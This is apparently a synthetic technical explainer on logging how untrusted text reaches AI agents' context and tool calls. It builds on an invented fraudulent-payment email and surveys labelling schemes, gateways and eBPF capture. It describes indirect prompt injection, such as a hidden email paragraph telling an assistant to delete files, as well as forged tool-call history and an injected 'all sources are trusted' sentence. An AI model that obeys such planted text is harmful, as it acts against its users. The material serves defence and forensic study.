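# Trust-boundary logging for AI agents: recording how untrusted data reaches model context and tool calls

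## What trust-boundary logging is and what ordinary agent logs leave out

Trust-boundary logging records each time outside text reaches an AI agent's model and each action the agent takes afterwards. An *agent* is a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting it use tools and read their results. Many agents read email, web pages and files that strangers can write, and can also move money or delete folders. With a trust-boundary log, someone investigating a suspicious payment can work back to the text that came before it and to the people who could have written that text.

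The *harness* is the program that runs the agent's loop. It assembles the *model context*, which is everything the model receives for one call: standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results that have come in. The model returns either an answer or a *tool call*, a request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again until the model returns an answer. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the handling of a user's request into eight stages. Outside text can enter at several of them: with the list of available tools, with retrieved documents, with tool results, and when the harness assembles the final prompt.

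A *source* is any channel that brings content into the model's context. A *sink* is a tool call or output that can disclose data or change something outside the model. An agent is at risk when it has both a source that outsiders can write to and a powerful sink. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, gives an example in which a user asks for a summary of new mail. One message looks like a delivery notice, but its HTML hides a paragraph telling any AI assistant to delete as many files as it can and never mention it. The user's request and the attacker's paragraph arrive in the same context, as the same kind of tokens. This is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an outsider plants instructions in content that the agent reads as data. In direct prompt injection, the attacker controls the prompt itself. The slides also cite EchoLeak, a real case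 in which a single email made Microsoft Copilot send out files.

### The Norwood payment

In an invented example, a company's accounts assistant is an agent with access to a mailbox, the supplier database and the bank. A user asks it to pay Norwood Printing (request U1). The assistant reads an email from outside the company (E17), in which the sender gives account 9028 and says payments must now be instant. It looks up the supplier record (S4), which lists account 4471. It then calls the `instant_payment` tool with account 9028 (T3) and saves that account in a memory note for next time (N1).

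Norwood may really have changed banks. Or a fraudster wrote the email. An ordinary log of the run looks much the same in both cases:

| Step | Operation | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model call | Input with role "user": pay Norwood Printing (U1) |
| 2 | `read_email` | Result with role "tool": the email, with account 9028 and the line about instant payments (E17) |
| 3 | `lookup_supplier` | Result with role "tool": Norwood Printing, account 4471 (S4) |
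| 4 | `instant_payment` | Arguments: Norwood Printing, account 9028; result: accepted (T3) |
| 5 | `save_note` | Arguments: Norwood Printing now uses account 9028 (N1) |
| 6 | Model call | Output: a message confirming the payment |

The table's layout follows OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does. Its *Gen AI* list of fields covers the messages sent to the model, each with a role, and the names, arguments and results of tools. Many real logs hold less than the table does, because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes message content opt-in and lets the logging software filter or truncate it.

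Even if the company switched everything on and lost nothing, so that the log was complete in the usual sense, it would still label both E17 and S4 as results with the role "tool". Anyone who knew the mailbox's address could have written E17, whereas only people with editing rights in the supplier database could have written S4. The list of those people is in another system and may have changed since. The email's sender line is weak evidence of who wrote it, since senders can forge it. OpenTelemetry has a field for a data source's identifier, but that field names a store and doesn't record who can write to it. For a retrieved document, the standard calls for at least an identifier and a relevance score, but the score doesn't help identify the author.

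An investigator who opens this log a month later will have questions such as these:

- Who could have written E17, and who could have edited S4?
- Did the whole of both texts reach the model in the call that produced T3, or had the harness cut or summarised one of them?
- Does 9028 appear anywhere else the assistant could have got it, such as an older note?
- Would the assistant have chosen `instant_payment` without the email?
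- Did the person behind U1 have authority to accept new bank details, or only to pay a bill?
- When a run next month reads N1, how will anyone know that the note began as a line in an outsider's email?

A fuller ordinary log can answer some of these questions. Recording the exact input to every model call is enough for the second, and a text search can answer much of the third. But recording more prompt text does not answer the first.

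Zhang and colleagues ask for part of what is missing. They want applications to log the source, the author or connector, and the freshness of each retrieved document. For text that comes in through a tool, as E17 did, they list checks on its format, whether it reads like an instruction, and its position in the prompt, but nothing about who wrote it.

The investigator also can't rely on asking the assistant why it acted. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on working agent applications, does not count an agent's statement that it has disclosed something as proof of a leak, and checks the application's state instead. An agent's explanation of its reasons deserves at least as much caution.

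### What makes a boundary

The term *trust boundary* comes from threat modelling, the practice of examining a system's design for ways someone might attack it. Engineers draw a data-flow diagram of the system's processes, data stores, outside entities and the flows between them. They then mark the trust boundaries, which Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* defines as the places where the trust zone changes as data flows through the system. Microsoft's *Trust boundary* gives firewalls and connections to third-party services as examples.

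The analyst then asks which threats apply to each element of the diagram. The usual checklist is STRIDE, which Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* expands as spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. If E17 is a fraud, it involves at least spoofing, because the sender poses as Norwood, and elevation of privilege, because someone with no right to make payments obtains one through an assistant that has that right. Logs have traditionally been used to counter repudiation, which is doing something and then denying it.

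A Shostack + Friends Blog review of a paper by Laurens Sion and colleagues notes three meanings of "trust boundary". For agent logs, a workable definition is a place where data passes between parts of a system that different parties control, or that follow different security rules. Kim, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps*, add that the boundary is the change in security assumptions, not the interface where the data crosses. In the Norwood run, `read_email` and `lookup_supplier` might use the same connection and return text in the same format, but E17 comes from the public and S4 from inside the company.

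Kim and colleagues also show why passing a check at the boundary is weak evidence of trustworthiness. They reviewed 75 publicly reported security incidents from 2014 to 2025 in which the receiving system had validated what it accepted and the validation had worked as designed. In the SolarWinds attack, for example, the software update carried a valid signature, but the signature did not establish that the build process had produced the update from the intended source code. In 64 of the 75 incidents, the questions the check left open included who was behind what crossed the boundary. Similarly, E17 could be a well-formed message from an authenticated mail server and contain a valid account number, but that would not show that Norwood had changed banks. A *crossing record*, the log entry that the harness makes when data passes a trust boundary, therefore has to include more than the fact that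 the data passed inspection.

### Where the labels come from

The idea of labelling data and carrying the label along with it is fifty years old. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave every file, variable and user a security class and defined how classes combine. A value computed from items of classes A and B takes the class A ⊕ B, the lowest class into which both A and B may flow. A program may store that value in a place of fixed class C only if information may flow from A ⊕ B to C. Denning's main concern was secrets leaking to lower classes, but her distinction between *explicit* and *implicit* flows also matters a good deal for agents. In the statement "if a = 0 then b := c", there is an explicit flow from c to b when a = 0, because the statement copies c into b. There is an implicit flow from a to b whether or not a = 0, because anyone who looks at b afterwards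 may learn something about a, even though the statement never copies a.

In the MITRE report *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Kenneth Biba shifted the question from who may see information to who may corrupt it. He compared a direct threat to an assault with a knife and an indirect one to poison in somebody's food. Guarding against an indirect threat requires knowing, at each access, "both the ultimate source and transfer path" of the information, which is nearly a specification for a trust-boundary log.

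Purdue University's *Integrity* lecture notes describe Biba's policies. Under the strict policy, a program may not read anything less trustworthy than itself, so the accounts assistant could not open outside mail. The low-water mark policy allows the reading but lowers the program's integrity level to match anything less trustworthy it reads. An audit version also lowers the level of whatever the program writes to. In the Norwood case, the assistant drops to an outsider's level when it reads E17, and reading S4 doesn't raise it again. T3 goes out at that low level and N1 inherits it. These labels record contamination but don't prevent it, so the audit policy is the closest precedent for a label kept for investigators. It is also crude, because a payment to the correct account, 4471, would have carried the same low integrity level.

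*Taint tracking* labels data while a program runs. The system marks data from an untrusted source, and the mark follows the data as the program copies it and computes with it. Fenton's Data Mark Machine, an early design that Denning describes, tagged memory and also assigned a class to the program's current position, which let it catch implicit flows. Plain taint tracking doesn't label the program's position. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of information flow in agents, criticises the FIDES defence for a similar omission, because its confidentiality guarantee ignores control flow that depends on the data. This omission is serious for agents because a planted sentence may steer the model's actions. The line in E17 about instant payments can change which tool the model calls without any of its words appearing in the arguments. Taint tracking also can't follow data through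 the model itself, which has no assignments to carry a mark.

### Three uses of a label

In an agent log, a *trust label* records who could have written a piece of content. The same label can go to the model, to a program that blocks actions, or to an investigator. These uses are worth distinguishing because each places different requirements on the label.

A harness can tell the model that E17 comes from outside by wrapping it in a notice. The UT Austin slides recommend labelling provenance and separating the task from retrieved content, but they point out that a defence made only of prompts relies on the model under attack to enforce it.

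A harness can use the label to block actions. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the running program carries an integrity label that drops when the program reads from an untrusted website. If the program later writes to a sink that requires the user's level of integrity, the result is a runtime error. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) blocks tool calls that don't fit the pattern of known legitimate runs. It instructs the model to report where each argument came from with every call. This is convenient, but an investigator can't treat the report as independent evidence because it comes from the agent under suspicion.

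The harness can also record the label and let the run continue, which is called trust-boundary logging. A blocking system must decide before the payment is sent, and if it wrongly blocks one, a supplier goes unpaid. A log can label more data, and in more detail, because excess labels only add to the investigator's reading time. The drawback is that logging doesn't stop the payment, so the money still goes to whoever holds account 9028.

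### Exposure, content match and influence

With labels in place, an investigator can make three separate findings about the payment:

- *Exposure*: E17 was in the model context when the model chose T3.
- *Content match*: the account number in T3, 9028, appears earlier in E17.
- *Influence*: E17 changed T3, so that without the email the assistant would have done something else.

The first two do not establish the last. The user might also have typed 9028 into U1, in which case the match with E17 proves little. Influence can also occur without a match, as in Denning's implicit flows. If the email had only contained a complaint about slow transfers, and the model had picked `instant_payment` for that reason, a search for shared text would find nothing.

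*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a forensic study of simulated bank transfers, shows how easily someone reading logs can conclude more than the evidence supports. It uses 64 cases from AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection. In one case, an agent reads a bill, sends money to the account on it, and cites an input called "in-3" as its basis. The tool log establishes which account was used in the transfer and that it appeared earlier in the bill. Establishing that the agent cited the bill requires a separate table that matches "in-3" to a record. Even with that table, the records don't establish why the agent chose that account.

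Yun and colleagues gave such logs to two language models acting as investigators. Without the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found every earlier appearance of the value, but in 26 of the 28 cases that needed the table, it asserted a link that its evidence could not support. Twenty-two of those assertions were correct, so a test that checked only whether answers were correct would have passed them. With the table, Sonnet reached a properly supported finding in 24 of the 28 cases. A simple matching program gave the justified answer every time, with or without the table, which included declining to answer when the evidence was insufficient. The researchers removed the table deliberately, so their figures don't measure how often real logs lack one.

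*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, explains why influence is harder to establish than the other two. A harness can directly log which inputs a call used, but showing that the call depended on one of them requires testing what would have happened otherwise, such as by replaying the run or removing the input. The order of the steps does not establish dependence. The survey also distinguishes influence from justification, since a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. If E17 was fraudulent, N1 is such an item, and it will still be in memory when the next Norwood invoice arrives.

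## Drawing the boundaries and labelling sources

Before a harness can put a trust label in a crossing record, someone has to define the labels and decide which sources get them. That requires listing everything the agent reads and everything it can do, then deciding for each source who could have written the text.

### Taking the inventory

Whoever sets up the log first lists the channels that can put text into the model context. These include user messages, retrieved documents and tool results. Tool descriptions, which describe what each tool does, are easier to miss. When a tool runs on another company's server, that company writes the description. Memory notes carry over text from earlier runs, files may have been downloaded, and a message from another agent can repeat anything that agent has read. Microsoft's safety guidance for its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, also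 lists stored chat history and context providers, which are components that insert memories, user profiles or search results.

The next step is to list the sinks. Microsoft's rule of thumb is that whatever an agent can do in response to a user's prompt, it can also do because of a model's mistake or a prompt injection. The list therefore needs to include more than the tools that the designers expect the agent to use with outside text. In the Agent Framework guidance, a sink's risk depends on its side effects, the sensitivity of the data, how reversible the action is and how much it affects. Some tools that seem only to read are sinks too, because fetching a web page, for example, sends its address to an outside server, and the address can contain a secret. In the Norwood run, `save_note` is a sink because it changes what later runs will read.

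Then, for each channel, the person doing the inventory works out who can write to it, including people who usually don't. A shared folder that three accountants use is open to the public if one of them once created a public editing link. Securing the connection doesn't change who can write, so a public mailbox is still open to anyone even if `read_email` connects to it securely. A good answer names the group of people, the permission that lets them write, and the date somebody last checked that permission.

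An inventory describes one configuration of the agent and goes out of date when someone connects another tool. A post from the Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting agents to tools, says the risk of a tool such as `search_emails` depends on the other tools in the session. The post cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar tool and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. A calendar previously judged harmless therefore needs to be reviewed again once the agent can run code.

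### Why a message's role is a poor guide to its origin

Most harnesses already attach a role to every message, but the role is nearly useless to investigators as a trust label. The Agent Framework guidance has a table that uses roles in roughly this way, giving "system" the highest trust and marking "user", "assistant" and "tool" as untrusted. The table is sensible advice for a developer deciding where to put text, but labels based on it can't separate E17 from S4, and they rank U1, which the company's own employee typed, no higher than either.

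*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a security layer for agents that also tags text by channel, with one tag for user commands and another for tool responses. The layer would sign inputs too, but the mail tool's signature on E17 wouldn't identify the author.

A message's role can also be wrong. Microsoft's guidance warns that context and history providers can insert messages with any role, including "system", and that someone who compromises the storage for saved sessions could change the roles to give text more authority. *Trusted Message History*, from the documentation of another agent toolkit, Strands Agents, explains that a message history can contain tool-call and tool-result blocks as well as plain text. If an application accepts history from an outside caller, for example in the body of a web request, the caller can include a result that no tool returned. In the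 Python version of the toolkit, when the most recent message contains a tool-call block, the agent runs that tool on its next invocation without calling the model, so whoever wrote the block has chosen both the tool and its arguments.

Suppose someone did this to the accounts assistant. The log would contain an `instant_payment` call under the assistant's role, and an investigator who took the role as proof of origin could spend days trying to explain a call the model never made. The harness can prevent this by recording whether each block came from a model response it received, a tool it ran, or history that someone stored or submitted. Strands Agents recommends that applications build history only from their own output, or load it from storage that only they can write to.

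The model can't supply the missing origin either. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking more from the text's style than from its role tag.

### Choosing the label levels

GitHub has a fairly developed labelling scheme based on authorship. Its integrity filtering controls which issues, comments and pull requests (proposed code changes) an agent gets to see, and it sorts them into five levels:

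| Level | What gets it |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes that the project has accepted into its main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Items from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Items from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Items from people with no history in the project |
| Blocked | Items from accounts that the maintainers have barred |

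An item's level depends on who wrote it and who has vetted it since. A maintainer can raise a stranger's comment to "approved" by adding a label, and another label can lower it again. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the designers didn't rely on judging the content because attackers rephrase their instructions or split them across fields, and maintainers have to keep adjusting a content filter until its false alarms make it unusable. GitHub Next admits that labelling by authorship is also vulnerable, because comments from a maintainer's account still count as approved if an attacker takes it over.

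FIDES, which blocks tool calls according to the labels on what the agent has read, has only two integrity values, which Microsoft's documentation calls "trusted" and "untrusted". Two may be enough for deciding whether to block a call, but an investigator needs more, because "untrusted" could mean any stranger on the internet or one supplier with a login. It is better to log the group of possible authors and derive the trust level from that. If the company later decides to trust suppliers less, it can then recompute the levels, which it couldn't do from the two labels alone.

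The record should also include the evidence for each source label. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) separates claimed provenance from authenticated provenance, and the same distinction can be applied to labels. E17's sender line is a claim. A supplier database that requires a login to edit S4 gives better evidence of its source, as long as the logins are secure.

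Annotators would probably also find it easier to agree on who wrote a piece of content than on whether it can authorise an action. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), annotators agreed only moderately on which content could authorise an action (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.608, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### Sources with more than one author

A public mailbox is an easy case. Things get harder when people with different rights write in the same place.

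An internal wiki that lets clients comment needs separate labels for the page and for each comment, because a tool that fetches a page written by employees may return the comments along with it. Labelling the whole wiki "staff" would give a client's comment the same standing as company policy, while labelling it "outsider" would give the company's payment rules the same standing as spam.

A single database record can mix trusted and untrusted data. An order system may let only employees create orders, while the "delivery instructions" field holds whatever the customer typed. The FIDES documentation gives "internal database" as an example of trusted data, which is right only if no field contains text from outside.

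Some tool results contain items by different authors, as when a mailbox search returns nine messages from colleagues and one from a stranger. Other tools flatten a structured record into one piece of text. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack in which a GitHub issue contains a bug report followed by a paragraph disguised as a system message. Both get the label "untrusted" because they arrive in one tool result, which does no harm in itself, since the same stranger wrote both. But the example code also puts the author's account name in that text. GitHub supplies the name, so it is the one part an investigator could rely on, yet it gets the same label as the stranger's words.

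A list of approved domains is not enough when a trusted website carries user posts. A software company's help site may host a forum, and the official pages and forum posts can share a domain and a valid certificate. As in many of the incidents that Kim and colleagues reviewed, the certificate check passes without establishing who wrote the text. Sometimes the harness can distinguish official pages from forum posts by the path in the web address. If it can't, the whole page should get the label of the least trusted person who could have written any of it. FIDES combines labels in the same way when one context contains several pieces of content.

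Forwarded mail is hard to label even when its metadata is accurate. If a colleague forwards E17 to the assistant with the words "please deal with this", the mail server correctly names the colleague as the sender, but the outsider wrote nearly all of the text.

### Labels per tool, per record and per field

These cases suggest labelling in as much detail as possible, but detail costs work, and some of the work never ends.

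| Granularity | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Per tool | One declaration for each tool | `read_email` gives a colleague and a stranger the same label |
| Per record | Author details from the source, and code that understands them | A customer's text in an employee's record; forwarded mail |
| Per field | A map of who can write to each field, which someone must keep current | Quoted text inside a field; a harness that merges fields before it labels them |

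The Model Context Protocol has a per-tool label called `openWorldHint`, which declares whether a tool deals with outside entities or a closed domain. A tool without the label is treated as open. The tool's own server sets the label and could set it falsely, so the protocol requires clients to treat hints from untrusted servers as untrusted. A company should write the labels for its own log and use such hints only to decide which tools to examine more closely. A draft proposal from GitHub and OpenAI would add trust and sensitivity annotations to the protocol. It is also undecided whether annotations should attach to tool responses, which would allow finer labels.

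Labelling per record requires code written for each source, which GitHub Next calls a guard. The GitHub guard reads the metadata in a response and, for example, treats a review comment from a collaborator as approved. A separate program compares the labels without interpreting them, so adding a source such as Jira requires only a new guard. A company with many data sources still has to write a guard for each one.

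FIDES uses the label on each item that a tool returns, if there is one. Otherwise it uses the label declared for the tool, and if the tool has none either, it combines the labels of the tool's inputs. A similar mix would suit most logs, with per-record labels by default, per-field labels where an outsider can write into an employee's record, and per-tool labels for everything else.

Somebody will forget to label a tool, so unlabelled tools need a default. According to Microsoft's May 2026 post, FIDES treats them as trusted, though Microsoft asks readers whether a stricter default would be better. The documentation gives the default as "untrusted", which is safer for a system that blocks actions. A log can instead record "unknown", which is more accurate than either. Investigators will treat the text as cautiously as if it were marked "untrusted", and the person who maintains the labels can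 search for "unknown" to find the missing ones.

### Five boundaries inside the harness

So far the boundaries have been between people who can write different things. Data also crosses boundaries inside the harness, on its way from a prompt to an action. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, audited the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer with access to its files, its stored passwords and the command line. They drew a data-flow diagram and, at each trust boundary, asked what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component handles the transition. The result was a list of five boundaries, each with its own sinks and a question for the code to answer:

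| Boundary | Sinks | Question |
|---|---|---|
| B1: text entering the prompt | Prompt builder, memory writer | Is this text safe to place in trusted instructions? |
| B2: values reaching execution | Commands, code loading, skill loader | Is this value safe to pass on? |
| B3: actions reaching resources | Files, sandbox, network interfaces | Does the action stay within its limits? |
| B4: data leaving | Web requests, logs, error messages | Is this safe to send out? |
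| B5: callers reaching functions | Request handlers, skill installation | May this caller use this function? |

The list is useful for checking an inventory because it includes sinks that people tend to forget, such as the memory writer and the log. The log is a sink because a harness that writes passwords to it discloses them to everyone who can read it.

The audit also produced rules for scanning source code, which could help find a channel or sink that the inventory missed. With these rules added, the better of two scanning tools flagged at least one involved file for 163 of 217 published vulnerabilities that weren't used to write the rules. But only six of 50 findings checked by hand in the then-current OpenClaw code were real, so anyone using the scanner for an inventory should expect to discard most of its output.

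A log that records the five boundaries still needs labels based on authorship. If the Norwood email was a fraud, the payment would still pass most of these checks, because account 9028 is a well-formed value, the request goes to the company's own bank, and the assistant is allowed to use `instant_payment`. Only the question at B1 is relevant to E17, and even there the email arrives as data and doesn't need to look like an instruction. The taxonomy covers weaknesses in code and expressly excludes failures that depend on the model's judgement of meaning. It also excludes repudiation, on the grounds that the integrity of audit logs is a separate concern.

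### Fixed and adaptive boundaries

All the labels described so far stay the same whatever the user asks for. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, argue that a defence needs a boundary that changes with the task, because agents often can't finish a job without relying on outside text. For example, an agent booking a table has to use information from the restaurant's website.

ATrust starts by trusting only the user's request, q. If ℰₜ is the set of trusted items after step t, then ℰ₀ = q. After each tool call, a small model splits the result into segments and tags each as related or unrelated to the task, given everything in the trusted set so far. ATrust condenses the related segments into new trusted items, Δℰₜ, and appends them:

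ℰₜ = Append(ℰₜ₋₁, Δℰₜ)

The agent then plans its next tool call from its memory and the enlarged set. ATrust excludes content that has nothing to do with the task, whether it is an advertisement or an injected command, and does not try to detect malice.

Zhang and Lu tested ATrust on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 long tasks in which the agent needs to follow some of the outside instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, ATrust cut the share of successful attacks from 37.80% to 4.37%, and the agent completed 61.13% of its tasks under attack, compared with 55.52% with no defence. CaMeL, a defence that derives its rules mainly from the user's request, stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks.

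An ablation tested the moving boundary's contribution by keeping the same tagging model but fixing the trusted set to only the user's request. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, the attack success rate rose from 3.61% to 14.04%, while task completion under attack fell only from 46.20% to 42.58%. Most of the benefit of adapting the boundary was therefore in security, which is a little odd for a design meant to reduce overblocking.

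There is a strong case for adaptive boundaries in a defence, because whether it is reasonable to rely on a text depends on the task, and a fixed label can't capture that. For example, an agent can reasonably take an invoice number from an outsider's email, but not new bank details.

For a log, the case for fixed labels is stronger. With fixed labels, the same email gets the same label in every run, and an investigator can check that label against permissions and edit histories. An adaptive label comes from a model that has read the suspect text, so an attacker's words can affect it. Adding the sentence "The following information sources are all trusted and useful" to the injections raised the attack success rate against ATrust from 3.61% to 12.11%, though that is still far below the 50.19% with no defence. Relevance to the task also doesn't show who wrote the text. E17 names the right supplier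 and gives an account number for the payment the user requested, so a test of relevance would probably accept it. ATrust relies on injected instructions pulling the agent away from the user's task, and a fraudulent change of bank details doesn't do that.

In GitHub's scheme, the label on a comment doesn't depend on the task, but each workflow sets its own minimum level. GitHub Next suggests that an agent that rewrites code should see only merged content, while one that sorts bug reports has to read what the public submits. A log can follow the same division by fixing the authorship label when the agent reads the content and recording any task-dependent decision separately, along with the version of the rule or model that made it. If the agent reads an issue on Monday and a maintainer approves it on Tuesday, the Monday record should keep its original label.

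### A boundary table for the accounts assistant

The inventory for the Norwood example might produce the table below. The assistant has three sinks: the payment tool, the memory note and its reply to the user.

| Source | Possible authors | Label | Reason | Sinks reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The assistant's developers | Developer | Only they can change the text | All |
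| Description of `instant_payment` | The bank | Partner | The bank's server supplies it | All |
| User's request (U1) | The employee who logged in | User | Company login, though pasted text may have another author | All |
| Outside email (E17) | Anyone who knows the mailbox's address | Outsider | The sender line is only a claim | All |
| Colleagues' email | Staff, and outsiders through forwarded text | Staff for new text, outsider for quoted text | The mail server checks the sender, not the origin of every line | All |
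| Supplier record (S4) | Employees with editing rights | Staff | The database restricts editing, and no field takes outside text | All |
| Memory note (N1) | The assistant, drawing on what it had read | Outsider | The assistant had read E17 when it saved the note | All, in later runs |

The last column is the same in every row because the assistant has a single context, and any text there could affect any tool call. It is useful to have this written down before an incident. If the company gave the mailbox to a second agent that had no payment tool and could pass on only an invoice number, the row for outside email would change to show that such email could influence payments only through that number.

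The table also makes poor labelling easier to spot. One sign is that nearly everything is labelled "untrusted", which tends to happen with cautious schemes. The Agent Framework guidance puts three of its four roles in that category, and under FIDES one untrusted issue makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes it. If 98% of a week's records have the same label, an investigator can learn very little from the label.

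The opposite mistake is to treat every internal source as trusted. GitHub's filter counts every item in a private repository as approved, even though a company may have invited contractors or customers into it. For each source labelled "staff", someone should look for ways an outsider's text could get in, such as a web form, a forwarded message or a file import. S4's label is correct only if there are none. If the company later opens a portal where suppliers can edit their own bank details, the "staff" label will be wrong, but S4 will look the same in the log.

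## Choosing where to capture crossings

The boundary table lists what the log has to cover. The code that writes the records can go inside the harness, at a gateway that relays the agent's traffic, or in the operating system of the machine that runs the agent. No single position captures enough data to answer every question about the Norwood payment, and updating the agent is more likely to break logging in some positions than in others.

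### Inside the harness

Code inside the harness can record email E17 as the mail server delivered it, with its headers and message identifier, before the harness reduces it to a block of text. The harness also assembles the context, so it can list exactly which pieces went into the model call that produced T3. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, a tool for auditing agents that logs through an extension to the harness. The extension, which the agent cannot access, records the complete context before each model call, the request sent to the provider, every tool definition and tool call, and each step in which the harness selects, inserts or changes a memory.

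The drawback of logging in the harness is that the harness keeps the only record of its own behaviour. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran five coding harnesses while separate processes recorded what passed between harness and model and what ran on the machine. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, or sent one with an invalid argument, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. As a result, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, although the records looked complete and nobody had tampered with the harness. If an accounts assistant with the same fault requested a payment to 9028 together with two other tool calls, was refused, and then requested the payment alone, the log would contain only the last request.

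### At a gateway

A gateway relays messages between the agent and the model or tools it calls, and can copy them on the way. A gateway on the model API receives each request as the model will get it, including the assembled context, and each reply, including any tool calls the model generates. A gateway on the tool protocol receives the calls that the harness actually sends to a tool, and the results.

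Logs from both the model gateway and the tool proxy are useful because harnesses don't always run what the model requested. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's screen and mouse, compared model replies with the actions that followed. One harness turned an instruction to scroll down by five wheel clicks into a scroll up by 600 ticks. Another silently discarded every tool call after the first. In the Norwood run, the model gateway would record that the assistant asked to pay account 9028, and the tool proxy would record that the bank's server received and accepted that request.

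The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't provide such records. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the protocol, lists the lack of a default audit trail as a separate threat. *Mandato* (2026) fills the gap with a proxy that the agent treats as the tool server. The agent and the real servers need no change beyond a new address. Tools that run on the user's own machine often exchange messages with the harness directly, so no network gateway receives them. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) handles these tools by starting the tool server itself and relaying its messages. It distinguishes calls that succeeded, calls that ran but returned an error, calls that the server rejected before running them, and calls during which the server crashed. If an error is ambiguous, it treats the call as having run, which is right for a payment tool because a request that ended in an error may still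 have moved the money.

A gateway covers only the traffic that passes through it. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) notes that an action that bypasses the gateway leaves no direct signal. Whoever sets up the gateway therefore has to close the other routes. Mandato's tool servers accept connections only from the proxy. Dai and colleagues confined their GPT-5.5 runs to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. Anthropic offers a managed setting for its coding agent, Claude Code, that makes a company's gateway the only model endpoint a machine may use. Even then, according to Anthropic's gateway documentation, two checks go straight to Anthropic's own servers, one of which concerns the safety of a web domain the agent is trying to fetch from.

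### In the operating system

On Linux, eBPF lets an administrator attach small programs to events in the kernel, the core of the operating system. These programs can report every process that starts and every file that a process opens, whether or not the harness logs them. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu et al., 2026) uses eBPF to follow an agent's activity through processes and ordinary files. In a controlled test, its monitor reconstructed a chain from one process through a file to another process. The application's own trace lacked this chain. The monitor added 0.2–3.5% to running time.

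Agent-Warden does not record prompts or replies. It would record very little for the accounts assistant, because that agent runs no commands and works through remote services. Operating-system capture is much more useful for agents that write and run code.

| | Harness | Gateway | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content coming in | Text, plus whatever the source supplies about its author | Text in model requests; tool results at the tool proxy | Files and connections; text only if a probe can reach it before encryption |
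| Assembled context | Yes, piece by piece | Yes, as one finished request | Only through such a probe |
| Tool calls | As the harness reports them | As the model requests them and as the tool receives them | As the processes, file accesses and connections that follow |
| System effects | What the tools report | What the tools report | Activity on that machine, but not inside the bank |
| What an update can break | Hooks into functions and internal formats | Parsing of new fields; relaying, if the gateway alters messages | Probes that depend on how the developer built the program |

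### Avoiding dependence on the application's internals

Developers of a harness can update its logging code whenever they change the harness, but someone logging another company's agent may have to repair the logging after every release. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, for example, the format of Claude Code's saved transcripts is internal, and anything that matches events to those transcripts can break on any release.

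The alternative is to capture data at an interface that the program must use and that other software also relies on. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentSight* that system calls (a program's requests to the kernel) and network protocols change far more slowly than agent frameworks. The model API and the tool protocol also change slowly, though they gain new fields more often than system calls and network protocols.

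Anthropic advises gateway operators to treat headers and body fields as open lists, because a gateway that forwards only the fields it recognises will break the next feature that adds one. Rewriting or redacting a request can also make the provider reject it, so Anthropic's advice is to "inspect without modifying". Holding a reply until it is complete makes Claude Code stall. A gateway can avoid these problems by copying the raw bytes for the log, forwarding the original immediately and parsing the copy afterwards. If a new field breaks the parser, someone can fix the parser and rerun it on the saved bytes.

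Operating-system probes don't require changes to the harness's code, but they still depend on how its developer built the program. They usually read encrypted traffic by attaching to the system's shared encryption library. According to the documentation for eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, Claude Code and programs built on Node.js contain their own copies of that library, so the tool has to find where to attach inside each program. It can't read traffic from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, this way. OpenTelemetry now has a stable eBPF tool that captures model and MCP traffic without code changes, but it runs only on Linux and can't always recover application-specific details.

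Wherever the capture code goes, it still depends somewhat on the software around it. After each update, somebody should run a short task with known tool calls and check that they all reach the log.

### Boundary tracing in AgentSight

Zheng and colleagues call their method *boundary tracing*. It captures the agent's conversation with the model and its effects on the machine separately, then links the two:

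1. AgentSight attaches probes to the encryption library's `SSL_write` and `SSL_read` functions. It copies each request just before encryption and each reply just after decryption, and joins replies that arrive in fragments.
2. Other probes report new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter in the kernel drops events from any process that isn't the agent or one of its descendants.
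3. A program outside the kernel links model replies to system events using three signals. Process lineage ties an event to the agent that started the process. Timing ties it to a reply that came shortly before, within a window of 100–500 milliseconds. Argument matching looks for filenames, web addresses or commands from the reply in the system calls that follow.
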